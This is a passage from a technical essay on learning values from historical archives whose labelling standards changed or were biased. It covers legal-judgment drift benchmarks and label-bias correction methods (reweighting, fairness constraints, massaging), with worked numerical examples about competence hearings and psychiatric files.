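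| History | Files that meet the standard of 1950 | Files that meet the standard of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer condition | 300 | 300 |
| Mislabeling | 100 | 100 |
| Narrower standard | 300 | 100 |

Autism researchers in the United States do both kinds of re-reading. A surveillance network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates how many eight-year-olds are autistic. Between 2000 and 2016, according to *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism*, its clinicians judged children's health and school records for themselves, which separates a doctor's errors from the diagnostic standard. They counted children who met the criteria but had no diagnosis, and left out diagnosed children whose records held too little information to show that the criteria were met.

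Wiggins, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of autism spectrum disorder surveillance status*, instead kept the files the same and changed the standard, judging 2012 records from Atlanta by the criteria of two successive editions of the American psychiatric manual. They wanted to check an earlier result from the network, in which the two sets of criteria agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) Agreement that close would be evidence that the new criteria were not the main cause of any sharp rise or fall in diagnoses between the two editions.

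Re-reading is limited because reviewers see only what the first examiner wrote. Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment suggests that those notes may depend on the standard the examiner had in mind. An examiner in 1950 who expected to find a disorder may have filled the file with signs of it, and a reviewer would then confirm false labels. Developers may also want language models to do the re-reading, but Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, in *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), found that models became less accurate at identifying overruled precedents as the cases got older.

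The dates when criteria changed are easier to collect. If a label becomes rarer in the year a new definition takes effect, the definition is a likely cause, but a steady decline between revisions needs another explanation. Early studies put autism at four or five cases per 10,000 children, according to *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*. People then thought of autism as a very severe condition that usually came with intellectual disability. The American Psychiatric Association first published criteria for it in 1980 and revised them in 1994 to include milder forms such as Asperger disorder. Someone who compared early and modern figures without knowing these dates could mistake the effect of a broader definition for an epidemic.

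This kind of dating is possible on a large scale for court decisions because they cite the provisions they apply. Akarajaradwong and colleagues took 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts or groups of courts and compared the text in force on the day of each decision with the text current in September 2026. In just over half of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed. But new wording doesn't always change the standard. When the researchers gave 13 language models the current text instead of the old one, the models' answers scored 0.45 points lower out of ten on cases where the rule itself had changed, but no lower on cases where only the wording had. A court can also change a standard by reinterpreting the same words.

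Dissents can show what people disagreed about at the time. A judge who thinks the witnesses were mistaken disputes the facts. One who points out that the court acquitted other people for the same conduct alleges bias, and one who calls the statute unjust objects to the standard. The psychiatrists at St. Elizabeths who protested against the criminal law on sex between men were also objecting to the standard. A lack of dissent proves little, though, because many courts don't publish dissents, a psychiatric file usually contains only one doctor's opinion, and the people with the most reason to object were often the patients and defendants.

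An independent outcome, such as a heart attack, is one that does not depend on the examiner's judgment. Suppose half the people with the condition and a tenth of everyone else have a heart attack within ten years. If the condition became rarer, the number of heart attacks per 1,000 people should fall from 220 to 140. If the examiners of 1950 mislabeled people, the number should be 140 in both periods. If the standard narrowed, it should be 220 in both. Better treatment could also reduce the number, so a fall would not prove that the condition became rarer.

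Commitment to a hospital would be useless as an outcome here, because the label itself can lead to commitment. A suitable outcome is also hard to find for the old diagnosis of homosexuality. Even if the diagnosed men were unhappier than other men, police raids and forced treatment could explain the difference.

### Brown and Dai's model of biased labels and a changing truth

*Label Bias, Label Shift* (Brown and Dai, 2020) combines biased examiners and a changing population in one model. Each person belongs to a privileged group A or a disadvantaged group B and has a hidden true label Z and a recorded label Y. A label of 1 is the desirable outcome, such as getting a loan. Only two of the four possible labeling errors can occur in the model. Someone in group A who should have a 0 gets a 1 with probability ρ_A, and someone in group B who should have a 1 gets a 0 with probability ρ_B.

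Between training and later use, either the groups' base rates or the flip rates can change. Suppose 30 per cent of group B truly qualify for loans and the lender wrongly records a fifth of them as unqualified. The recorded share is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. Some years later it is 18 per cent. The share who truly qualify may have fallen to 22.5 per cent, since 0.225 × 0.8 = 0.18. Or 30 per cent may still qualify, but the lender now wrongly records two fifths of them as unqualified, since 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Brown and Dai note that a change in flip rates is technically concept shift, because the same person now has a different chance of receiving the label.

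The researchers tested a plain classifier and five fairness methods on simulated data and on a modified set of 1994 census records. In the simulation, each person had a single score, which averaged 5 for people whose true label was 1 and 2 for the rest. They varied the base rates from 20 to 40 per cent and the flip rates from 5 to 25 per cent. Some versions of the data had errors only in group B's labels, while others had errors in both groups' labels. Most methods performed well under most combinations, even when the base rates or the bias differed between training and testing.

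The two main exceptions were Calibrated Equalized Odds and Reweighing. Calibrated Equalized Odds adjusts a trained model's outputs to make error rates more equal across groups. What it learned depended heavily on whether the training labels contained errors in both groups or only in group B, but little on how many errors there were. Reweighing gives each combination of group and label its own weight in training. When the test labels had equal flip rates in both groups, a model trained with Reweighing could look unfair even though it was fair by the true labels.

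Errors in the labels can make a perfect model appear biased. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 300 of whom truly qualify, and a model approves exactly those 300. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the unqualified people in group A are recorded as qualified, and 20 per cent of the qualified people in group B are recorded as unqualified. Group A then has 440 people recorded as qualified, of whom the model approves 300, or 68 per cent. Group B has 240, and the model approves all of them. The model therefore appears to disadvantage group A by 32 percentage points. If only group B's labels contained errors, the model would approve everyone recorded as qualified in either group, and the apparent gap would be zero.

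This calculation doesn't depend on anything specific to Reweighing, so the robustness that Brown and Dai report for other methods may not extend far beyond their tests. In those tests, the simulated score easily separated the two kinds of people, and they trained models only on data in which both groups had the same true base rate.

The model also assumes that a true label exists at every date and means the same thing each time. This works for a disease or an unpaid loan. When a standard narrows, as in the example with 300 labels in 1950, the model has no good place for the change. If Z means "meets the standard of the year", then the truth fell from 30 to 10 per cent, although no person changed. If Z means "meets the standard of 2000", then the examiners of 1950 had an error rate of two ninths, although they followed their rule correctly. To describe the change accurately, a model would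 need a separate term for the standard:

Y_t = G_t(s_t(F))

Here F is the facts about a person, s_t is the standard at date t, and G_t is the process that turns the correct answer under that standard into a recorded label, including any examiner errors. F changes if the condition becomes rarer, G_t changes if examiners become fairer, and s_t changes if the standard narrows. Brown and Dai's model has no s_t because it starts with the true label.

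### Experiments on court records

A model trained on old court decisions can do worse at predicting newer ones. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PILOT*, trained a language model to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court would find violated. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted violations that are correct with the share of actual violations the model finds. The model scored 0.796 when the training and test cases were drawn at random from the same years, and 0.677 when the test cases all came later than the training cases. Tests on randomly mixed years can therefore make a model look more reliable than it will be in use.

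Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, asked whether the age of the training data was responsible. For each of six tasks, they split the training data by date into two equal halves, trained one model on the older half and another on the more recent half, and tested both on still later documents. The model trained on recent data did better on every task. In predicting which articles were violated, it had a macro-F1 (an average of F1 that counts every category equally) of 52.3, against 47.7 for the model trained on older data. Only two of the six tasks used court cases, and the other four involved assigning topics to legislation.

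A model trained on both halves did slightly better than one trained only on the recent half, so the old data were still useful. Santosh and colleagues also tried training on one period at a time in chronological order. This helped on three tasks, but on the others, including both tasks with court cases, it made the models fit the latest period too closely. They also found that the vocabulary of documents with a given label had changed over time, though this can happen without any change in the law. Label shift can't be the whole explanation, because it assumes that documents with a given label stay the same.

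*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a larger test, using about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026. The models read the facts of each case and predicted whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or rejected it. Two general-purpose models trained on decisions from 2008–2013 had macro-F1 scores of 67.2 and 68.2 on other decisions from those years. On decisions from 2022–2026 they scored 46.9 and 41.0, losses of 20.3 and 27.2 points. Two models with extra training on legal texts lost 11.2 and 12.2 points, but they started from lower scores.

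Part of this loss occurs because the newer cases are harder. Even general-purpose models trained on decisions from 2022–2026 scored only 60.3 and 59.1 on that period. The models trained on old decisions scored 13.4 and 18.1 points lower than those models, which is a better estimate of how much old training data reduces scores.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and some of its figures differ between tables. The smaller general-purpose model's score on its own period, 2008–2013, is 64.4 in one table and 67.2 in another. With the lower figure, its loss would be 17.5 points instead of 20.3. The neural models also did worse than a simple baseline that counts words and gives more weight to unusual ones. Within each period, the baseline averaged 79.8 and the best neural model 64.7. Ovcharov blames the neural models' short reading window and the way they break Ukrainian words into fragments.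 The baseline's score also fell over time, by 27.9 points according to a companion paper, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026). The outcome labels came from an automatic search for phrases in the rulings, so a change in how courts word their decisions could be mistaken for a change in how they decide cases.

General-purpose models trained on the newest decisions did well on the oldest ones, with scores of 69.3 and 68.6. Ovcharov attributes this to legal language being additive, meaning that a court in 2024 still uses most of the old law along with the new. The oldest cases may also be easier. When trained on the three periods in chronological order, the general-purpose models improved on new cases without getting worse on old ones. Training in reverse order lowered their scores on the newest period by 12 to 14 points. These results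 come from only one or two runs for each model.

If law only accumulates, old decisions remain valid examples of part of current law, but this can't be true of decisions that applied a standard people have since abolished. In the Thai audit, 11 per cent of Supreme Court decisions and 60 per cent of Constitutional Court rulings cite law no longer in force. The Ukrainian study measures changes in statutes and procedure, such as those under martial law, and its data contain no criminal cases. A court that dismissed a debt claim in 2010 on grounds that no longer exist did nothing people now consider shameful. The results show that models trained on old decisions can be unreliable, but not how a model would handle a moral standard that people have rejected.

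*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) comes closer to that question with a set of tests on Korean law. In one example, a court found a doctor guilty of performing an early abortion at the woman's request. The Constitutional Court later ruled against the abortion provisions, which lost their force retroactively. The model has to choose which dates for the act and the trial would still lead a court to the original result. GPT-5 (August 2025) answered 33 per cent of these questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 63 per cent with the most reasoning. Guessing would give 25 per cent. With the most reasoning, it scored 49 per cent when the old norm governed the case and 77 per cent when the new one did. Gemini 3 Flash scored 77 per cent overall. The test has only 100 questions, drawn from 54 precedents.

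Another part of the benchmark tests whether models can identify why a judgment changed. The possible causes are society's general moral and legal outlook, the text of the law, its interpretation by the courts, and the factual circumstances. In one example, an earlier court hesitated to treat forced sex within a continuing marriage as rape, and a later court treated it as rape. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 identified the cause 24 per cent of the time when society's outlook had changed and 78 per cent of the time when the factual circumstances had changed. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to choose changed facts in general, while Gemini tended to choose changed social norms. A value learner with GPT-5's tendency would often mistake a moral change for a factual one. But the benchmark includes only clear changes and allows one cause for each, whereas a court may reinterpret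 a statute because society's outlook has changed.

The preference for new norms also appears in Chinese cases. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half applied the Civil Code of 2021 and half older statutes, because the relevant events had happened earlier. Nine models had to name the right provisions in the right version. With reasoning turned up, all nine scored above 0.70 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. In most of their errors, they applied the new code to an old case. In separate tests, the same models could usually tell which version a provision came from and answer questions about which version applies when, so they evidently had much of the information they needed but failed to use it. A hint about these rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from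 about 0.14 to about 0.5.

Models can also err in the opposite direction. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that models tested on LawShift, an earlier benchmark, kept using outdated legal concepts after lawmakers had amended the statutes. Both results may occur because models apply the law that appears most often in their training data. This would explain both if the data covered the Civil Code well but lacked the amendments.

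### What counts as the correct label

Methods for handling drift treat the newest period as correct. Santosh and colleagues test their models only on later documents because they see limited practical need for good performance on past ones. Cao and colleagues give a precedent less weight the older it is. This makes sense for a lawyer who wants to predict next year's decisions. For the fall from 30 to 10 per cent, this approach makes the labels of 2000 the target whatever caused the fall, and uses the labels of 1950 only if they help predict the later ones.

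Methods for label bias treat a hidden truth as correct, and that truth might agree with the records of 1950, with those of 2000, or with neither. A fourth history also fits the figures, in which 300 people had the condition in both years and the examiners of 2000 missed 200 of them. A drift method would reproduce those examiners' mistakes. A method for label bias could correct them, but only with outside evidence or an assumption about the truth, such as equal base rates. If the standard changed, someone has to choose which standard to use, and estimates of error rates can't settle that choice.

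The Thai, Korean and Chinese benchmarks use the law that governed each case as the authority. By that test, if the standard narrowed, the 300 labels from 1950 and the 100 from 2000 are all correct for their dates. This works in law because legal systems have rules about which version of a statute applies to which events. A value learner could use the same approach to learn which standards courts and doctors once applied, but it would still need to know which one to adopt.

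If a developer in 1950 had trained a system to infer values from the files at St. Elizabeths, a drift method that took the newest period as the standard would have treated the latest diagnoses of homosexuality as correct. The commitments under the Sexual Psychopath Act would have counted as correct under the law in force. A method for label bias could have rejected both the diagnoses and the commitments, but only if the developer already believed that the psychiatrists were wrong.

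## Correcting by reweighting

The weights of 1/3 and 9/7 in the last section corrected for an outdated base rate in an archive whose labels were correct. Researchers also reweight archives whose labels are wrong. The developer leaves every diagnosis or verdict as the examiner wrote it but makes some count more than others in training. This works only if the errors follow a particular pattern and the developer knows something about the truth that the archive does not contain.

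### A biased archive of competence hearings

At a competence hearing, an examiner decides whether a person can manage their own affairs. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 hearings from each of two groups, A and B. Each group has 500 mild cases, in which 90 per cent of the people are truly competent, and 500 severe cases, in which 10 per cent are, so 500 people in each group are competent. The examiners judge everyone in group A correctly. In group B they judge every incompetent person correctly but declare half of the competent people incompetent, in both mild and severe cases.

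| Cases in group B | Truly competent | Recorded as competent | Estimate from the record | Estimate after weighting by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 450 (90%) | 225 | 45% | 71% |
| 500 severe cases | 50 (10%) | 25 | 5% | 14% |

A model that gives each kind of case its most common label will call everyone in group B incompetent, because the examiners found only 45 per cent of even that group's mild cases competent. It will call the mild cases in group A competent, so it recognises 90 per cent of the competent people in group A and none in group B. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments with a similar result. Adding label bias to the training data harmed the models' fairness more than underrepresenting the disadvantaged group did, and especially affected how many of that group's positive cases the models found.

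Suppose the developer counts each of group B's 250 "competent" records three times. The mild cases then have a weighted count of 675 "competent" records and 275 "incompetent" ones, so the estimate rises to 71 per cent. The severe cases have 75 "competent" and 475 "incompetent", which gives an estimate of 14 per cent. The model now classifies the mild cases as competent and the severe cases as incompetent, as it does in group A.

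Reweighting gives the right decisions here but the wrong estimates. An estimate of 90 per cent in the mild cases would require a weight of 11, and an estimate of 10 per cent in the severe cases would require a weight of about 2.1, so no single weight for the group can produce both. Any weight between about 1.2 and 19 would produce the right decisions, which could be enough for a court that only wants a yes or no. But a system that uses the estimates as probabilities, for instance to judge how risky it is to overrule someone's wishes, would make mistakes.

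The weight of 3 comes from comparing the groups. In group A there is one competent person for every incompetent one, while in group B's records there is one competent person for every three incompetent ones. Tripling the weight of group B's positives makes the ratios equal. This correction is right only if the two groups really have the same share of competent people.

### Definitions of the fairness constraints

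Researchers write assumptions like this as fairness constraints, equations that a classifier's decisions must satisfy across groups. Let Ŷ be the classifier's decision, with Y* again the truth and G the group.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to give positive decisions at the same rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, which is the share of truly positive people who get a positive decision:

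P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds requires this and also the same false positive rate, the share of truly negative people who get a positive decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 0, G = B)

A classifier that calls the mild cases competent and the severe cases incompetent in both groups satisfies all three constraints. In each group, it calls half of the people competent, including 90 per cent of those who truly are and 10 per cent of those who aren't. But a developer who has only the archive can properly check just demographic parity, because it doesn't depend on Y*. For the other two, the developer has to use the recorded labels instead of the true ones, and a constraint that holds for the recorded labels may not hold for the true ones.

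### Jiang and Nachum's derivation

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that biased labels come from someone who intended to be accurate but was biased against some groups. In their mathematical model, the true labels satisfy a fairness constraint, and the recorded labels are the labels closest to the true ones that violate the constraint by a given amount.

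Let t be the true probability that a case is positive and q the probability that the examiners record it as positive. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖t) = q ln(q/t) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − t)]

It is zero when q equals t and grows as they move apart. In group B's mild cases, where t is 0.9 and q is 0.45, it is about 0.63. In the severe cases, where t is 0.1 and q is 0.05, it is about 0.02, so the average is about 0.32.

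The examiners could have stayed closer to the truth and still found only 250 people competent. If they had found 244 competent in the mild cases and 6 in the severe cases, instead of 225 and 25, the average would have been 0.30, the lowest possible for that total. Jiang and Nachum assume that real examiners deviate from the truth in this minimal way. The examiners in the example do not quite fit that assumption, because they were equally likely to misjudge every competent person.

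The next step is to find the form of such minimal labels. For demographic parity, give each case x a number c(x) such that the average of c(x)q(x) equals the group's positive rate minus the overall positive rate. If group B makes up half the archive, c is 1 for its members and −1 for everyone else. The recorded labels then solve this problem:

minimise the average of KL(q(x)‖t(x)), with the average of c(x)q(x) fixed at ε

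Here ε is the amount of bias, which is −12.5 percentage points in the example, because group B's recorded rate is 25 per cent and the overall rate is 37.5 per cent. The standard way to handle such a condition is to add it to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by an unknown number λ. Each case can then be solved separately. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[t/(1 − t)] + λc = 0

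and therefore

q/(1 − q) = t/(1 − t) × exp(−λc)

So the bias multiplies the true odds by a factor that is the same for everyone in a group. To undo it, divide by the same factor:

t/(1 − t) = q/(1 − q) × exp(λc)

A developer can't apply this formula directly, because the archive contains individual labels rather than the probabilities q, but can get the same effect by weighting the records. The developer gives each positive record the weight exp(λc)/(1 + exp(λc)) and each negative record the weight 1/(1 + exp(λc)). Among cases with the same features, the weighted positives and negatives are then in the ratio t to 1 − t, as the true labels would be.

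The weights also change how much each kind of case counts in total, so training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels in a population with a different mix of cases. The change can be large. If the examiners had recorded 244 and 6 positives, a factor of about 9.4 would restore the estimates of 90 and 10 per cent, but the mild cases would count 4.7 times as much as the severe ones. This doesn't affect a model flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately, but a simpler model that has to compromise between them will favour the mild cases.

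Jiang and Nachum prove that, if the weights are right and the probabilities vary smoothly with the features, a flexible enough model approaches the true labels as the archive grows. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)) for n records and D features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many records.

### Finding the weights

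The developer doesn't know λ, so Jiang and Nachum search for it with a loop:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure the difference between the group's positive rate and the overall rate.
3. Raise λ if the group's rate is too low, or lower it if the rate is too high, in proportion to the difference.
4. Recalculate the weights, so that a positive record in the group counts exp(λ) times as much as a negative one.
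5. Retrain the model and return to step 2.

They ran 100 rounds in their experiments. On the competence records, a model that outputs probabilities starts with an average of 25 per cent for group B, against 37.5 per cent overall. The first round raises λ from 0 to 0.125, so a positive record counts 1.13 times as much as a negative one. The loop continues until group B's average reaches group A's 50 per cent. By then a positive record counts about 4.8 times as much as a negative one, and the estimates are 80 per cent for mild cases and 20 per cent for severe ones. As before, the decisions are right but the estimates are wrong, because these examiners' errors don't have the form that the derivation assumes.

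For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the size of the violation depends on the true labels, which are unknown. Jiang and Nachum use the recorded labels instead, so their method tries to detect bias using the biased labels.

### Benchmark results

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets, covering bank marketing, crime rates in communities, reoffending, credit risk and income. On each, they used the three constraints defined above and a fourth, "disparate impact", which in their paper means demographic parity for a model that cannot see which group a person belongs to. Their method had the smallest violation of the constraint in 15 of the 20 tests, compared with an uncorrected model, a method that adjusts decision thresholds after training, and one that penalises violations during training.

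Meeting a fairness constraint can greatly increase the error rate. Under demographic parity on the crime data, the error rate rose from 11.6 to 30.1 per cent. But Jiang and Nachum measured error against the recorded labels, which they treat as biased in their theory, so the 30.1 per cent could be mostly corrections of those labels or mostly real mistakes.

In one experiment, Jiang and Nachum knew the true labels. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2". They then looked for weights for the training images that would make the model predict "2" for 10 per cent of images, the true rate. Measured against the true labels, the resulting model was 97.00 per cent accurate, compared with 88.18 per cent for an uncorrected model and 97.85 per cent for one trained on the true labels.

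This is good evidence that weights can repair decisions even when the errors, like those from random relabeling, don't follow the assumed pattern. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew the correct rate of 2s and about four fifths of the images of every other digit still had the right label. Someone correcting an archive of old diagnoses may have neither advantage.

### Blum and Stangl's model

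In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask when a fairness constraint makes a model more accurate. They assume that the best possible classifier for each group gives positive decisions to the same share of people, has the same error rate η, and makes its errors at random, so both groups have the same base rate. Labeling bias then turns each true positive in group B into a recorded negative with probability β, which must be less than 1. The competence hearings fit this model with an η of 10 per cent and a β of 50 per cent.

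Equal opportunity can recover the right decisions here. The developer considers only decisions that satisfy this constraint and chooses the ones that disagree least often with the recorded labels.

| People whom the model calls competent | Apparent mistakes in A | Apparent mistakes in B | True positive rates on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases in A, nobody in B | 100 | 250 | 90% and 0% |
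| Mild cases in both groups | 100 | 300 | 90% and 90% |
| Nobody in either group | 500 | 250 | 0% and 0% |

Without the constraint, the model classifies everyone in group B as incompetent, because that produces only 350 apparent mistakes. Under equal opportunity, it could do this only if it also classified everyone in group A as incompetent, which would produce 750 apparent mistakes. The correct decisions satisfy the constraint and produce 400, so the constrained model makes those instead.

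The right decisions satisfy equal opportunity on the record because the examiners wrongly found competent people incompetent at the same rate in mild and severe cases. The 250 people in group B whom they found competent are therefore a fair sample of all 500 competent people in the group, and 225 of the 250, or 90 per cent, are mild cases.

This only works if group A is large enough, or the bias weak enough, for wrong decisions about group A to be costly. If r is group B's share of the archive, the condition is

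(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2β) − η] > 0

The left side is 0.35 for the hearings. It would become negative if group B made up more than eight ninths of the archive, or if the examiners rejected more than eight ninths of group B's competent people. Calling everybody in both groups incompetent would then produce the fewest apparent mistakes. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extends the result to error rates that vary from case to case, but its most general version still requires that the most accurate classifier be fair by the true labels.

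Reweighting recovers the right decisions too. Blum and Stangl derive the weight for group B's positives from the share p of positives in group A:

weight = [1 − p(1 − β)] / [(1 − β)(1 − p)]

With p and β both one half, this is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The developer can work out β by comparing the groups' recorded shares, provided the true shares are equal.

Equalized odds fails, although it looks like a stricter version of equal opportunity. In group A, the right decisions give a false positive rate of 10 per cent. In group B, they call 275 of the 750 people recorded as incompetent competent, an apparent false positive rate of 37 per cent, but 225 of those 275 people really are competent. The constraint therefore rules out correcting the examiners' mistakes, because the correction counts as unfairness. If the model has to treat all mild cases in a group alike, and all severe cases alike, it can satisfy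 the constraint only by calling everyone competent or no one competent.

It is less clear whether demographic parity recovers the right decisions. Blum and Stangl conclude that it fails under labeling bias as well, but their counterexample removes records instead of changing labels. Suppose the court had lost the files of half the competent people in group B. The archive would contain 275 mild cases and 475 severe ones, so the right decisions would call only 37 per cent of group B competent, compared with 50 per cent of group A, which violates demographic parity. When the examiners only mislabel people, the right decisions still call half of each group competent. They also make fewer apparent mistakes than any other decisions that satisfy demographic parity, so the constraint recovers them. Sharma and Deshpande give general conditions under which this happens.

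Lost files are also the case that reweighting handles best. Losing half of the competent people's files halves the odds of competence in both mild and severe cases, which is the pattern Jiang and Nachum assume. Giving each remaining file for a competent person a weight of 2 restores the original rates of 90 and 10 per cent exactly.

Reweighting can fail when an archive has both missing files and wrong labels. Blum and Stangl describe a group in which a quarter of people are truly positive and the best classifier makes no errors. Suppose the group has 800 people, 200 of them positive, but two thirds of the 600 negative files are missing and examiners have mislabeled half of the positive people. The archive then has 100 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives. A quarter are positive, as in the other group, so the developer calculates a weight of 1 and changes nothing. But half of the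 truly positive people are labeled negative, so the model is as likely to reject all the truly positive people as to accept them all. Equal opportunity still recovers the right decisions in this example.

### Errors in both directions

Blum and Stangl's examiners make only one kind of mistake, so everyone in group B whom they call competent really is. Sharma and Deshpande give a formula that shows why this matters. In either group,

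recorded true positive rate = s × (real true positive rate) + (1 − s) × (real false positive rate)

where s is the share of recorded positives that are genuine. In the hearings s is 1, so the recorded and real rates are equal. If the examiners also declare some incompetent people competent, s falls, and a developer who makes the recorded rates equal may be making the real ones unequal.

The loan example in the last section showed that label errors can make a perfect model look unfair. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that requiring equal opportunity on the recorded labels can then rule that model out. In the paper's example, group A's labels are correct, but 70 per cent of the negatives in group B are recorded as positive.

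They also prove a more general result for two groups that are identical except that one has accurate labels and the other has errors at the same rate in both directions. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels must give positive decisions to truly negative people as often as to truly positive ones, so it can't distinguish between them.

In a test on census income data, Wang and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the women's labels in each direction and left the men's alone. Requiring equal true positive rates reduced accuracy from 91.6 to 88.3 per cent for women and from 80.4 to 73.0 per cent for men. The men lost more, although their labels were accurate. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) likewise find in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* that applying a constraint without regard to data bias can increase unfairness. In their analysis, training on biased data leads to significant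 violations of equalized odds, while demographic parity can remain robust to some errors by past decision-makers, which makes sense because it doesn't use the labels.

Wang and colleagues propose using estimates of the flip rates to correct the training process. In the hearings, the examiners reject half of the competent people in group B, so the formula counts each "competent" record as two competent people and minus one incompetent person. In the mild cases, 225 "competent" records become 450 competent people, and the number of incompetent people falls from 275 to 275 − 225 = 50. The estimated share of competent people is then exactly 90 per cent, and the same calculation gives exactly 10 per cent for the severe cases. So a developer who knows the flip rate can recover the probabilities as well as the decisions. But a developer can't learn the flip rate from the labels alone, and the simplest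 way to infer it is to assume, again, that the groups have equal base rates.

### The same records without any bias

Suppose the examiners of group B were right. Then only 225 of the 500 people with mild cases are competent, and 25 of the 500 with severe cases. The archive is identical to the biased one. A developer who assumes equal base rates will calculate the same weight of 3, and the model will classify everyone with a mild case as competent, including 275 people who are not. It will be wrong about 300 people in group B, compared with 250 if the developer had not reweighted the records.

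The developer cannot determine which version is true by testing the archive. The assumption that the groups are equally competent comes from outside the data, and the weight only carries it into the model. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "we're all equal", and a developer who chooses it is exercising authority as well as taking a technical step.

Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but defend the assumption in others by pointing to alleged crimes for which groups have very different arrest rates but similar rates of offending. This is the right kind of support because it relies on evidence other than the arrest records. *How to be fair?* (2024) offers a partial check using the data themselves. It works out which datasets could have resulted from label bias in a world with equal base rates, and finds that one of its example datasets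 probably did not, while another might have. Such a check can count against the assumption but can't confirm it, since the competence records would pass in both versions.

### Answers that nobody gave

A weight multiplies the number of records that contain a given answer. If no record contains it, the result is zero whatever the weight.

Suppose all 500 people with mild cases in group B have refused medical treatment, and the examiners regard refusal as proof of incompetence. They find none of these people competent, although 450 are. In the severe cases they still find 25 competent. Group B then has 25 recorded positives and 975 negatives, and a developer who assumes equal base rates will give each positive a weight of 39. This changes nothing in the mild cases, which have no positives to weight. In the severe cases, the positives have a total weight of 975 and the negatives 475, so the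 model estimates that 67 per cent of these people are competent. It classifies all the severe cases as competent and all the mild cases as incompetent, and is right about 100 people out of 1,000, compared with 500 without the weight.

The published guarantees do not cover this situation. Blum and Stangl assume that examiners reject competent people at the same rate in every kind of case and always accept some of them. Jiang and Nachum limit the size of λ, so a case can have no recorded positives only if it has no true ones. These conditions require that for every kind of person whom examiners wrongly condemned, the archive also contains people of that kind whom they did not condemn.

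An archive may meet this requirement for reasons that have little to do with fairness. In the hypothetical archive described at the start, psychiatrists diagnosed a mental disorder in 900 of the 1,000 files that mention a same-sex relationship. If a developer gives the other 100 files a weight of more than 9, the most common answer becomes "no disorder". Some of the psychiatrists who wrote those 100 files may have doubted that homosexuality was an illness, but others may have run out of time or not believed the patient. The weight amplifies all 100 files equally, so the corrected archive could give the modern answer largely because of haste or disbelief.

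### Examiners who believed in the old standard

Jiang and Nachum consider it natural to assume that the labeler meant to be accurate, and give the example of people who try to label correctly but have biases they may not be aware of. An examiner who knows what competence is but underestimates it in group B is one such labeler. Because the examiner is trying to judge accurately, the recorded decisions partly reflect the candidates' actual competence.

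The psychiatrists who diagnosed homosexuality at St. Elizabeths probably also meant to be accurate, but by a standard that people now reject. Like Brown and Dai's model, Jiang and Nachum's assumption doesn't specify which standard defines the truth. The psychiatrists' labels need little correction by their own standard, but by today's standard they were not aiming at the truth, so their sincerity is no reason to expect the labels to be close to it.

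The mathematics fails in the second case. By today's standard, the true probability that homosexuality is a disorder is zero. The KL divergence between a true probability of zero and any recorded probability above zero is infinite. Jiang and Nachum assume that bias multiplies the true odds by some factor. Zero times any factor is still zero, so if their assumption held, the archive would contain no diagnoses of homosexuality.

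Sincerity can make an archive harder to correct. An examiner who is merely prejudiced will often apply the standard inconsistently, leaving exceptions that a developer can weight more heavily. Examiners who sincerely believe that every homosexual patient is ill, and apply that belief consistently, leave no exceptions, so a developer who wants the archive to include the answer "no disorder" for those patients has to change the labels.

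## Correcting by relabeling, removing or redescribing records

The most direct way to supply an answer that an archive lacks is to overwrite its labels. The developer can also delete suspect records, hide some of their contents from the model, or ask new people to judge the old cases. Each method can repair an archive under some conditions, but each also loses some of the archive's information.

### Flipping labels

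*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a technique called massaging, which changes labels until two groups have equal rates of positive labels. The developer first trains a model on the archive to score how likely each person is to have a positive label. The developer then changes the highest-scoring negative labels in the group with the lower rate to positive, and the same number of the lowest-scoring positive labels in the other group to negative. Massaging changes these borderline cases in order to distort the data as little as possible.

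In the competence hearings of the last section, examiners recorded 500 of 1,000 people in group A as competent and 250 of 1,000 in group B. If M is the number of labels to change in each group, then

500 − M = 250 + M

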